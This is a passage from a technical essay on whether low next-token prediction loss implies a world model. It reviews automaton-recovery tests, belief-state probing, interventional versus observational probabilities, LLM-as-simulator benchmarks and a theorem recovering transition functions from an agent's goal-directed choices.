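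Models trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, and the highest on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. The higher losses alone prove little, because the entropy floor (the lowest achievable loss) may differ between languages. But the models' predictions also diverged more from each other on Italian and Finnish, and most on the Voynich manuscript, and this comparison doesn't depend on the floor. The divergence fits another of Dalla Riva's results. If two merged states differ only in contexts that never occur in training, two predictors can have the same optimal training loss but disagree about what comes next in those contexts.

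In another experiment, he varied the share of Lisp code in the training corpus that kept its brackets, and measured how much higher the loss was on code with shuffled brackets than on valid code. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. The training data had no labels marking which code was valid, so the models learned to separate valid from scrambled code just by predicting text that contained brackets. However, shuffling also breaks local patterns, such as an opening bracket before a function's name. The models may have learned these patterns without tracking how deeply the brackets were nested.

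### Near-perfect predictions from a wrong map

When a world is simple enough to write down completely, researchers can compare a model with it directly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for worlds that are deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or rejects the token as invalid. In a street map, for example, the state is the current intersection, and the token "north" either leads to another intersection or is invalid.

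In their definition, a model recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it can produce exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. They prove that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, meaning that the model gives a positive probability to every valid token and to no others. The equivalence concerns only which tokens are possible, so a model could meet the condition and still have a high loss. The equivalence also doesn't extend to models whose next-token prediction is almost exact.

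Their counterexample is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of board states. If the players choose at random among the columns that have room, its excess loss is also low, at about 0.02 nats per move, and all of it comes from the end of the game, after at least one column is full.

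To find such failures, Vafa and colleagues draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata. Provided that an automaton has no redundant states, any two of its states differ in at least one continuation that they allow. The difference may appear only after many tokens, so a test that looks one token ahead can miss it. They propose two tests that look further:

- The *compression test* takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the second. To accept a continuation is to give each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. In the taxi and Othello experiments they drew 30 samples, and a single mismatch counted as a failure.
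- The *distinction test* takes two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence but not the second. Precision is the share of the continuations that the model treats as distinguishing which really are.

Researchers trained three transformers from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks. Each model's top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. A linear probe, which is a linear function fitted to a network's activations, identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

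The researchers also tested two models from *Emergent World Representations* (2023), for which Kenneth Li and others had trained sequence predictors on lists of moves in the board game Othello. These models had become a standard example of sequence predictors that contain a world model. Li's team could read the board state from the activations, and when they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

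| Model's training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on every measure. The differences also affected whether the models could still finish a route or game after the researchers replaced some of their choices with random legal ones. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time with no replacements, but only 8% of the time with 10% of turns replaced. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 100% of the time at that rate. In Othello, with 10% of moves replaced, the championship model completed a fully legal game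 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had some streets with impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. So occasional errors in following a correct map don't fully explain the model's mistakes.

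However, some of the low scores do not reflect bad predictions. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and a perfect predictor of championship Othello would give almost none to a legal move that no expert would make. Both would have poor distinction recall, because the test counts every legal continuation. A low recall shows that the models trained on such data had not recovered the rules, but their probabilities may still have been right for that data.

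The random-walk model is a fairer case because its data were not restricted to efficient routes. It distinguished different states almost perfectly. It failed the compression test about half the time, but it passed every time when the researchers compared only the next turn. Its errors came from continuations further ahead, so a next-token test is unlikely to find them. Dalla Riva's theorem is similarly one-sided. Merging states that the text distinguishes raises the loss, but splitting one state into several codes does not, as long as the predictions for each code are the same.

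The scores also depend on how long the model trains. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression. With 75% of turns replaced, it produced valid routes 85% of the time, up from 74% in the original study. Next-token training can therefore exceed the 2024 figures, though longer training still left a substantial gap.

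Vafa and colleagues also gave eight large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of only 0.21, meaning that it often classed a further statement as possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 (the maximum is 0.40 in the paper's text, but 0.53 in its table, for Qwen 1.5 110B). These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The models also answered prompts after reasoning in words, so the scores measure something other than a base model's next-token probabilities.

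### Orbits without gravity

A model could pass both tests and still represent its world in a form that is little use for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore test how a model generalises after a small amount of new training. They choose a candidate description of the world's state, make small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state, and fine-tune the model on them. If the model has organised its knowledge around the state, its answers on unseen cases should also depend only on the state.

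In their main example, they trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, and then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational forces on them. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. The formula they found to fit these predictions made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

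The model may still have tracked what it needed for its original task. Kepler could predict where planets would be without the concept of gravitational force, and a model that tracks the shape of each orbit could do the same. The result counts against the stronger inference that a model that predicts orbits accurately also understands the mechanics behind them. It doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the model's original training and how much from the fine-tuning.

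The paper's Othello results are more relevant to the question of loss. Models fine-tuned to output the whole board sometimes produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the true one. This is unsurprising given Dalla Riva's theorem, because a model can use the same code for two boards without increasing its loss if they have the same next-move probabilities in every context that occurs.

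### Belief states

A model that sees only text can at best track how probable each hidden state is, given the text so far. These probabilities are called a belief state. Suppose that the hut's stove either burns every night of the winter or never burns, with equal probability. A warm morning still has a probability of 0.8 with the stove and 0.4 without. After one warm morning, the probability that the stove is in use rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and after two it is 0.8. The correct forecast for the third morning is then a 0.72 probability of warmth (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4). The belief state should be the same after "warm, cold" as after "cold, warm", and the compression test checks for this kind of equivalence.

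A perfect predictor needed no such belief in the original hut, because the caretaker tossed new coins each evening and last night's stove had no bearing on tomorrow's entry. Low loss can push a model to track a hidden state only as far as that state affects later text.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside small transformers. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. In one of their processes, the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. They trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then found a linear map from its activations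 to the triangle that reproduced the fractal.

In another of their processes, some beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The transformer's activations separated these beliefs too, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see it. Accurately predicting the next token at a single position doesn't require this separation. In a follow-up paper, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found that the transformers they studied approximated Bayesian updating, in a way shaped by how attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel.

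These experiments are good evidence that next-token training can produce a world model in sense 2, but their conditions were about as favourable as possible. The processes have only a few hidden states, those states constantly affect the output, and the researchers knew the correct beliefs before they looked for them. With ordinary text, no one can calculate the correct beliefs, and many hidden states rarely affect the text.

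*I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar in large models. It assumes that hidden concepts, each with a fixed set of possible values, generate both the context and the next token. Its theorem shows that a model's representation of the context is a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities if the model's next-token probabilities are exactly right, its output vectors are sufficiently varied, and the context and next token together determine the concepts. If the context and next token only nearly determine the concepts, the result is approximate and requires further conditions, including that certain tokens, taken alone, reveal almost nothing about the concepts.

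The linear function may not be reversible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, far more than a typical representation has dimensions, so different beliefs about the combinations can produce the same representation. Guaranteeing that a probe could recover the beliefs requires additional assumptions.

### Training a model's internal states to be consistent

A transformer can predict every next token correctly without having a belief state in its final-layer vector at each position. Teoh and colleagues define a belief state more broadly, as any summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the whole future. They point out that a transformer doesn't need one, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens. If a guest gives the name of their village on the first page of the diary and mentions it again on the fifth, the model doesn't have to carry the name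 through the pages in between. The whole model, with the full text in its context, still determines the probabilities of all future text, even though no single vector has to contain enough information to do so.

Next-latent prediction adds a second objective to training. A small network receives the transformer's current final-layer vector and the next token, and learns to predict the next final-layer vector. If this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the vector is provably a belief state. The vector gives the probabilities of the next token. Together with that token, it also gives the next vector, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the text.

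On the taxi task, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and reduced the vectors' effective number of dimensions from 160 to 53. With 75% of turns replaced by detours, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. But a transformer trained to predict several tokens at once also produced 95% valid routes with detours and used 58 dimensions, while its compression score was 0.64, no better than the ordinary transformer's. Most of the gain in robustness therefore doesn't seem to depend on better compression of equivalent routes.

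The results on text are more relevant to loss. On TinyStories, models trained with next-latent prediction reached about the same loss as models trained only to predict the next token, but linear probes on their internal states were better at predicting tokens up to 20 positions ahead. So two models with about the same loss can differ in how much information about later tokens a single internal state contains.

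In a larger experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 10.52 on that kind of text, against 10.83 for the version of next-latent prediction that looks one step ahead, a difference of about 0.03 nats per token. Both averaged about 58.8% accuracy on standard benchmarks. Someone choosing by loss would pick the ordinary model, although the other method had produced more consistent states on the taxi task. Nobody has yet run an equivalent of the street-map test on these larger models, so it's unknown whether they differ in the same way.

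Low loss on the internal prediction is not enough either. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves this with an extreme case. If a model gives every history the same internal vector, the next vector is perfectly predictable and the internal loss is zero. But the model can then do no better than predict each token with a probability equal to its overall frequency. In the flag example, its next-token loss would be 0.693 nats, when 0.325 is possible. Teoh and colleagues' method is partly protected against this collapse because it still trains on the ordinary next-token loss.

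The internal loss also depends on the arbitrary scale of the vectors. Dividing every vector by ten and multiplying the output weights by ten leaves every predicted probability unchanged but makes the squared error a hundred times smaller. More generally, Hong proves that any invertible linear change to the vectors leaves the predictions the same once the output weights are adjusted to match. A reported internal loss therefore means little without a measure of how much information about the next token the vectors retain.

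Hong also shows that a model's internal errors can grow even when its next-token predictions are perfect. Suppose that part of the internal vector has no effect on the output and changes at random from one token to the next. If the model predicts that this part will stay the same, its expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps it runs without reading new tokens, so after eight steps it is eight times the one-step error. The next-token loss on real text stays at its minimum. The error is harmless as long as no later computation uses that part of the vector. It matters for systems that feed their internal vectors back into themselves for several steps before producing a token, because the usual loss is measured only where there are tokens to predict.

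## How to test whether the predictions still hold when an action is imposed

A base model's distribution over the next token (sense 1) describes what tends to follow in a record, while a transition function (sense 3) describes what follows when someone takes an action. Even a predictor with no excess loss can be wrong about the result of imposing an action, because the people in a record usually had reasons for their actions, and those reasons may also affect the outcome.

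### A perfect predictor and a wrong decision

Suppose half of a hospital's patients with a disease have severe cases and the other half have mild ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment helps both groups.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who recover |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 45% | 60% |
| Severe, untreated | 5% | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 5% | 90% |
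| Mild, untreated | 45% | 80% |

The hospital recorded who received the treatment and who recovered, but not how ill each patient was. A perfect predictor of these records gives treated patients a 63% chance of recovery ((0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9) / 0.5) and untreated patients a 76% chance. Both figures are correct. Treated patients recover less often because nine in ten of them were severely ill before treatment.

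These are observational probabilities, which apply when an action is observed in a record. An interventional probability applies when someone imposes the action regardless of the patient's condition. If the hospital treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be severe cases, and 75% would recover (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9). If it treated nobody, 60% would recover. In Judea Pearl's standard notation, the first kind is P(recovery | treated) and the second is P(recovery | do(treated)).

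An administrator who picks the option with the higher predicted recovery rate will withhold the treatment. Then 60% of patients recover, when 75% would have recovered with treatment. The regret is 20% (1 − 0.60/0.75), even though the predictor's excess loss is zero.

More training on the same records would not help, because a predictor that gave the interventional figures, 75% and 60%, would have an excess loss of about 0.046 nats on the outcome word. Training for low loss would therefore push it away from those figures.

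No analysis of the records alone could find the answer either. Suppose a second hospital tosses a coin to decide whom to treat, and its treatment does harm, so that 63% of treated patients and 76% of untreated patients recover. Its records have the same statistics as the first hospital's, but its administrator would be right to withhold the treatment. We can conclude from the records only that between 31.5% and 81.5% of patients would recover if everyone were treated. The treated half contribute 31.5 percentage points. Nobody saw how the other half would have responded to treatment, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 50. If nobody were treated, the range would be 38% to 88%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which policy is better.

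An agent's regret depends on what happens when it acts, so low regret across enough goals does yield interventional probabilities.

### When the two kinds of probability agree

Observational and interventional probabilities agree if the context includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome, and if every action occurs in every situation in the record.

If the hospital recorded severity, a perfect predictor would give the four recovery rates in the table, and each would be the interventional probability for patients of that severity. To get a figure for all patients, the administrator would use back-door adjustment, which means averaging these rates using the share of severe cases among all patients (50%) rather than among the treated (90%).

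The context doesn't have to include everything that affects the outcome. The weather affects how warm the mountain hut is, but the caretaker's coin tosses don't depend on the weather. The chance of a warm morning is therefore 0.8 if someone lights the stove and 0.4 if someone leaves it unlit, the same as the chances with and without ash in the stove. Randomised trials also rely on this independence, since assigning treatment by coin toss keeps it from depending on the patient's condition.

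The second condition would fail if the doctors treated every severe case. No record would then show an untreated severe patient, and a predictor could give such a patient any chance of recovery without increasing its loss. Rare actions cause a milder form of this problem. Under the original 90% rule, untreated severe cases make up 5% of patients, but they would make up 50% if the hospital stopped treating people. An error on those cases would then count ten times as much. Even with severity in the context, an excess loss of 0.01 nats on the old records could become 0.1 nats under the new policy. This would raise the limit on the average error from 0.07 to 0.22.

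The problem grows quickly when actions come in sequence. If a plan has ten actions and the doctors took each one a tenth of the time, the whole sequence appears in about one record in ten billion.

All of this assumes that what people write down doesn't depend on the outcome. A hospital's files may nearly meet this assumption, but published text often doesn't. For example, a doctor may write a case report only because the patient's recovery was surprising.

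### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A related error can arise once a model starts to act, because the record it continues then contains its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. The expert's record omits the prize's location, so a perfect predictor of that record gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert has opened a box, the predictor gives a 100% probability that the prize is inside.

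Now suppose the model chooses the box by sampling from its own predictions. The choice contains no information about where the prize is, so the chance of finding it is 50%. The model still predicts a 100% chance, because in the record whoever opened a box knew what was inside. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions and learn about the world only from their results.

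The hospital's predictor would make the same mistake if it assigned treatment at random. It would predict a 63% chance of recovery for each treated patient, as though a doctor had examined them first, when the correct figure is 75%.

The error can also outweigh real evidence. In a longer example, Ortega and colleagues consider a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When a model pulls an arm and wins nothing, the odds that this arm is the best, rather than any particular other arm, should fall to a third. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's, the pull alone multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. In three runs of 20 pulls, a model that made this error settled on the best arm only once. When it treated its pulls as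 interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why a model can get stuck on a bad choice.

In text, the hidden cause is whatever the writer knew or intended. If a base model continuing the hut's diary happens to write that the road is closed, it will continue as if the guest writing the entry had seen the closed road. The difference between this and treating the statement as an imposed action is small when later observations reveal the hidden facts, but can be large otherwise.

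Ortega and colleagues propose keeping the expert involved during training. The model acts, the expert shows what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The researchers describe learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem and argue that more data wouldn't solve it. A base model trained on a corpus learns only from recorded demonstrations, since nobody can ask its writers what they would have written after the model's own words.

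One way around the problem is to record agents whose inputs are fully known. *From Word to World* trains simulators on logs of GPT-4o acting in text-based environments. GPT-4o chose its actions using only the text it had seen and its own reasoning about that text. A simulator that receives the same text therefore has everything about the run that could have influenced both the action and the result, so the condition that failed in the hospital holds by design. However, this doesn't guarantee that every action occurs in every situation, and it doesn't help with text that people wrote for their own reasons.

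### What text leaves out and what it contains

*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026), a companion to the earlier *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, argues that much of what determines human writing is absent from the text, including facts, intentions, goals, institutions, beliefs and physical circumstances. A model with zero excess loss on the text averages over whatever the text leaves out, as the hut's diary model averaged over nights with and without the stove.

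Corielli's example is a source that emits zeros and ones, either in strict alternation or by fair coin tosses. The predictor can't see which of these two regimes applies, and a run of tosses can alternate by chance. If it gives the alternating regime a probability of 90%, it correctly gives a probability of 95% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) that the next digit will continue the pattern. If the digits are in fact coin tosses, the chance is 50%.

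Corielli calls this false authority. The pattern does continue in 95% of all histories that look like this one, so the prediction is not a mistake in the ordinary sense. But it misleads someone who relies on the pattern in a case where the coin determines the outcome.

An outside signal about the regime, such as a document or a tool's output, can reduce the gap. Corielli proves that a signal pointing to the coin makes the coin the more likely explanation only if the signal's reliability exceeds the probability of the alternating regime given the text alone. In the example, a signal that is right 80% of the time lowers the predicted chance of alternation from 95% to about 85%, one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 66%, and only a perfect signal lowers it to 50%. The model must also have learned what such a signal means.

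Corielli calls text sufficient when the circumstances it omits would add no information about the next token. A correct prediction about an action requires less than this, as the example of the weather at the hut shows. Omitted circumstances that would help predict the next token lead to errors about actions when they also influenced what people did. This probably happens often in text, because people who report actions rarely chose them at random.

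A defender of the prediction argument can reply that text contains reports of experiments, instructions and statements about causes, as well as records of what people happened to do. Suppose some of the corpus describes trials in which doctors tossed a coin to decide which of the hospital's patients to treat. To have no excess loss on those reports, a model must give treated patients a 75% chance of recovery and untreated patients 60%. The same model could then give a treated patient 63% when continuing a case note and 75% when continuing a trial report. Someone who wants to know the effect of an action would have to give the model a context like the trial report.

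This reply is correct in principle, and it answers the general objection that a model trained on text can't learn interventional facts. But low average loss is weak evidence that a model has learned them. If trial reports account for one in a thousand of the outcomes in the corpus, ignoring how the doctors assigned the treatment raises a model's loss by only about 0.00005 nats per outcome. A model that predicts the trial reports well also may not apply what they contain to a decision described in other words. Loss on the corpus doesn't measure whether it can, but researchers can test this by asking models to predict the effects of actions.

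### Language models as simulators

The obvious test is to impose an action in an environment that can be run and compare the actual result with the model's prediction. A 2024 study did this with text games and found that even strong prompted models were unreliable. According to a survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the models often failed to predict the exact state after an action that changed something, and struggled particularly with arithmetic and with changes that the environment makes by itself.

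*From Word to World* tests newer models in five environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (online shopping), and StableToolBench (calls to software tools). Given the history and the latest action, the model must reproduce the environment's next response exactly and predict whether the task has succeeded.

| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned model's consistency ratio |
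|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 71% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 59% | 66% | 79% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49% | not tested |

The prompted models were not trained on the logs used to fine-tune the others. Their scores are some evidence for the reply about text, because they seem to have learned a good deal from general training about what actions do. The low scores understate how much they learned. GPT-5's accuracy on TextWorld rose from 9% to 44% after three examples, which probably showed it the expected wording more than the rules of the game. But these were all commercial models that had been through post-training, so the scores don't show how much of this they learned from predicting ordinary text. Zhu also claims only that general text may give models implicit knowledge of the world,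 and adds that training on interaction logs can improve their predictions of what actions will do.

Models do better on a less demanding test. In *R-WoM* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, models had to choose between the true next observation and the most similarly worded other observation from the same run. Their accuracy exceeded 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model can pass this test without being able to generate the next observation itself, as a simulator must.

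*From Word to World* fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It trained them on 40,000 GPT-4o runs in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, and on 160,000 single-turn samples for StableToolBench. The paper reports no scores for the base models before this training, so it doesn't show what they had already learned from text.

The consistency ratio concerns longer runs, in which an agent acts inside the simulation and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of those replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start. In the first three environments, it averaged more than 0.9 for the Qwen simulator. In WebShop it averaged 0.67, largely because the simulator had to invent search results. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the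 ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. The ratio reflects only errors that change whether a task succeeds, so a simulation can score well and still get many details wrong.

The same experiments also show why it matters which actions appear in the record. One SciWorld simulator trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o, and another trained on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent whose runs were in neither training set, the ratio rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second. The total amount of data was the same, so the gain came from greater variety. However, the mixed data lowered the ratio for at least one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.87 to 0.75.

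### Errors after an imposed change

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) isolates the effect of an intervention more cleanly. Each of its 255 scenarios gives a model the Python code of a small service, such as a bank ledger, and a history of calls to it with the responses. Zhang then changes the service, either by replacing one token in the code or by overwriting stored data, and asks the model to predict the responses to 40 further calls. Because these calls are fixed in advance, running them with and without the change shows exactly which responses it affects.

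In one scenario, the service limits how many requests a user can make, and the edit makes it reject any request of size one. Three of the later requests fail for this reason. Three other responses change only because the service never counted the rejected requests, so a model has to track the changed count to predict them.

Ignoring the change gives the right response to 75.7% of all calls. None of the four models that Zhang tested did better, even when given the correct responses to earlier calls. But ignoring the change gets every affected call wrong, while the models got 54–62% of them right. Accuracy over all calls would therefore rank a method that ignores the intervention above models that predict many of its effects.

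When the prompts contained the models' own earlier predictions instead of the correct responses, accuracy on affected calls fell to 25–33%. In the median scenario, the first error came at the second or third call. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash ever predicted all 40 responses correctly, and it did so in 1.2% of scenarios. Its accuracy over all calls, affected or not, fell from 67% in the first ten to 54% in the last twenty.

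*Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) explains why such errors can accumulate. If a simulator reads all of its previous predictions at each step, every past error remains in its input and can cause new ones. For example, if the error at each step is 0.01 plus a tenth of the sum of all earlier errors, the error at step 40 is about 0.41. This is a worst case, and a single correct observation can remove much of the error, as the real search results did in WebShop.

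Confounding can't explain the failures in *CTE-Bench*, because the models had the full code and Zhang had fixed the future calls. The models failed to work out consequences that were largely determined by the information they were given. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy on affected calls from 62% to 81% when it could see the correct earlier responses, but only from 25% to 35% when the prompts left out the earlier future calls. A model that has learned the right interventional facts may therefore still be a poor simulator over many steps. Zhang doesn't identify any of the four models as a base model, and notes that the results don't support claims about the effect of the training objective.

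Training on the results of past actions also helps models predict what programs will output. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs, then tested it on new programs for the same 17 tasks. A language-model judge rated 77.9% of the fine-tuned model's predictions as matching the real terminal output, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted model. Some of the advantage came from knowing what results are typical for each task. Repeating a typical validation score for the task came within 5% of the true score 55% of the time, compared with 19% for the best prompted model and 78% for the fine-tuned model. Each prediction covered one complete run of a program, so the test doesn't show whether errors would build up over a series of actions.

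None of these studies reports how well a base model predicts the effects of actions before any further training. A researcher could easily test this by writing an environment's log as plain text, choosing the next action at random, and measuring the probability that the base model gives to each possible response. Random choice ensures that the action contains no information about hidden circumstances. To find out whether the model has learned anything about the action itself, the researcher would run the environment with and without the action and separately score the responses that differ, as Zhang did. Low loss on the model's training corpus can't substitute for good predictions of those responses.

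## How to recover a transition function from an agent's choices among goals

Low regret across enough goals reveals interventional probabilities because an agent's success depends on the results of its own actions. Richens and colleagues use this to calculate the environment's transition function, with a known limit on the error, by setting the agent goals and seeing its first action for each. Their procedure doesn't require observing the environment.

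### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a generator is either off or running, and an agent can pull its starting cord or press its stop button. When the generator is off, a pull starts it with probability 0.3. The stop button always turns it off, and neither action has any other effect. This is a controlled Markov process with two states and two actions, and the aim is to recover the 0.3 from the agent's choices.

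The generator meets the theorem's conditions on the environment: it has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other and see the full state. The agent's policy must also be deterministic, so that it always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.

A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions, one of which must occur now, at the next step, or eventually (with no deadline). A goal can also join several sequences of sub-goals with "or". The agent then has to complete only one of the sequences, and the goal's depth is the length of the longest one.

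Richens and colleagues limit the agent's regret to δ on every goal up to depth n. This limit concerns only how often the agent succeeds. They don't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or reasons in any particular way.

### A choice between two predictions

We then give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can pull the cord now and then have the generator start on at most 15 of 50 tries, or it can press stop now and then have the generator start on more than 15 of 50 tries. A try is a pull while the generator is off, so whenever the generator starts, the agent has to press stop before it can try again.

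The agent's first action commits it to one of the two alternatives. After that, it can't influence the number of successes, because each try succeeds with probability 0.3 regardless of what the agent does. It can only complete the tries, which is always possible because there is no deadline. In a larger environment, it might have to take a long detour back to the state where the tries begin, but Richens and colleagues prove that some policy returns there with probability 1. The highest achievable probability is therefore the binomial probability of at most 15 successes in 50 tries for one alternative, and of more than 15 for the other.

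The same goal can use any number k in place of 15. Around the middle of the range, the probabilities are:

| k | At most k successes in 50 | More than k successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

An optimal agent presses stop for every k up to 14 and pulls the cord from 15 upwards. It switches at the median of the binomial distribution, which is always within 1 of the mean, 50 × P. Dividing 15 by 50 gives an estimate of 0.30 for P.

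To find the switch, the questioner sets the goal with different values of k, starting afresh each time, and notes only the first action, so the agent never has to carry out the 50 tries. Halving the range of k at each step finds the switch in about six questions. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations.

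### How large the error can be

An agent with some regret may choose the less likely alternative, but only if its probability is at least 1 − δ times that of the other. The less likely alternative is 0.81 times as probable as the other at k = 14, and 0.76 times at k = 15. An agent with δ = 0.1 must therefore choose the more likely alternative at both values, so it switches exactly where an optimal agent does. With a larger δ, the switch can fall anywhere within a range of k.

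The theorem gives a limit that holds for every environment that meets the conditions:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the depth of the goals, not the number of tries. The first action is one sub-goal and each try adds two more, one for the attempt and one for its result, so 50 tries give a depth of 101. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1001.

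For 50 tries of the generator, we can compare this limit with the estimates that the agent's choices could actually produce:

| δ | Values of k where the switch can come | Estimate of P | Theorem's limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 14 to 16 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 11 to 19 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.205 |

The limit is conservative because its proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only a distribution's mean and variance. Richens and colleagues also derive a closer approximation for small δ and many tries, in which the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. For the generator at depth 1001, with δ = 0.1, this approximation gives an error of about 0.007, a third of the general limit.

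Greater depth can make up for higher regret. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the theorem guarantees the same accuracy for it at depth 901 as for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. For any δ below 1, the error can be as small as we like if n is large enough. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent must have learned an accurate model to pursue long sequences of sub-goals, even with a high failure rate.

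The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If one pull in 1,000 floods the engine, then at depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An optimal agent choosing between no floodings in 50 pulls and at least one will choose none, which has a 95% chance, but so would an agent that believed flooding was impossible. The optimal agent would switch to "at least one" only when the goal involved about 700 pulls. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with some regret or a limited depth need not learn such transitions. By contrast, the method exactly recovers the probability of a transition that is certain or impossible.

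How much the theorem shows about a real agent depends mainly on the range of its goals. The generator goals are questions about a probability, posed as tasks, so an agent that does well on them reveals the probability. But an agent could be good at repairing machines and finding engineers without being good at goals like these. The theorem excludes such agents by assuming low regret on every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs far fewer goals, about n for each transition, but these are the artificial generator goals. They expect that other sets of tasks would also suffice, and leave identifying them to future work.

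### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

The theorem gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that agents with only immediate goals don't have to learn a model. Even if an agent is optimal on every goal that the next state must satisfy, its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

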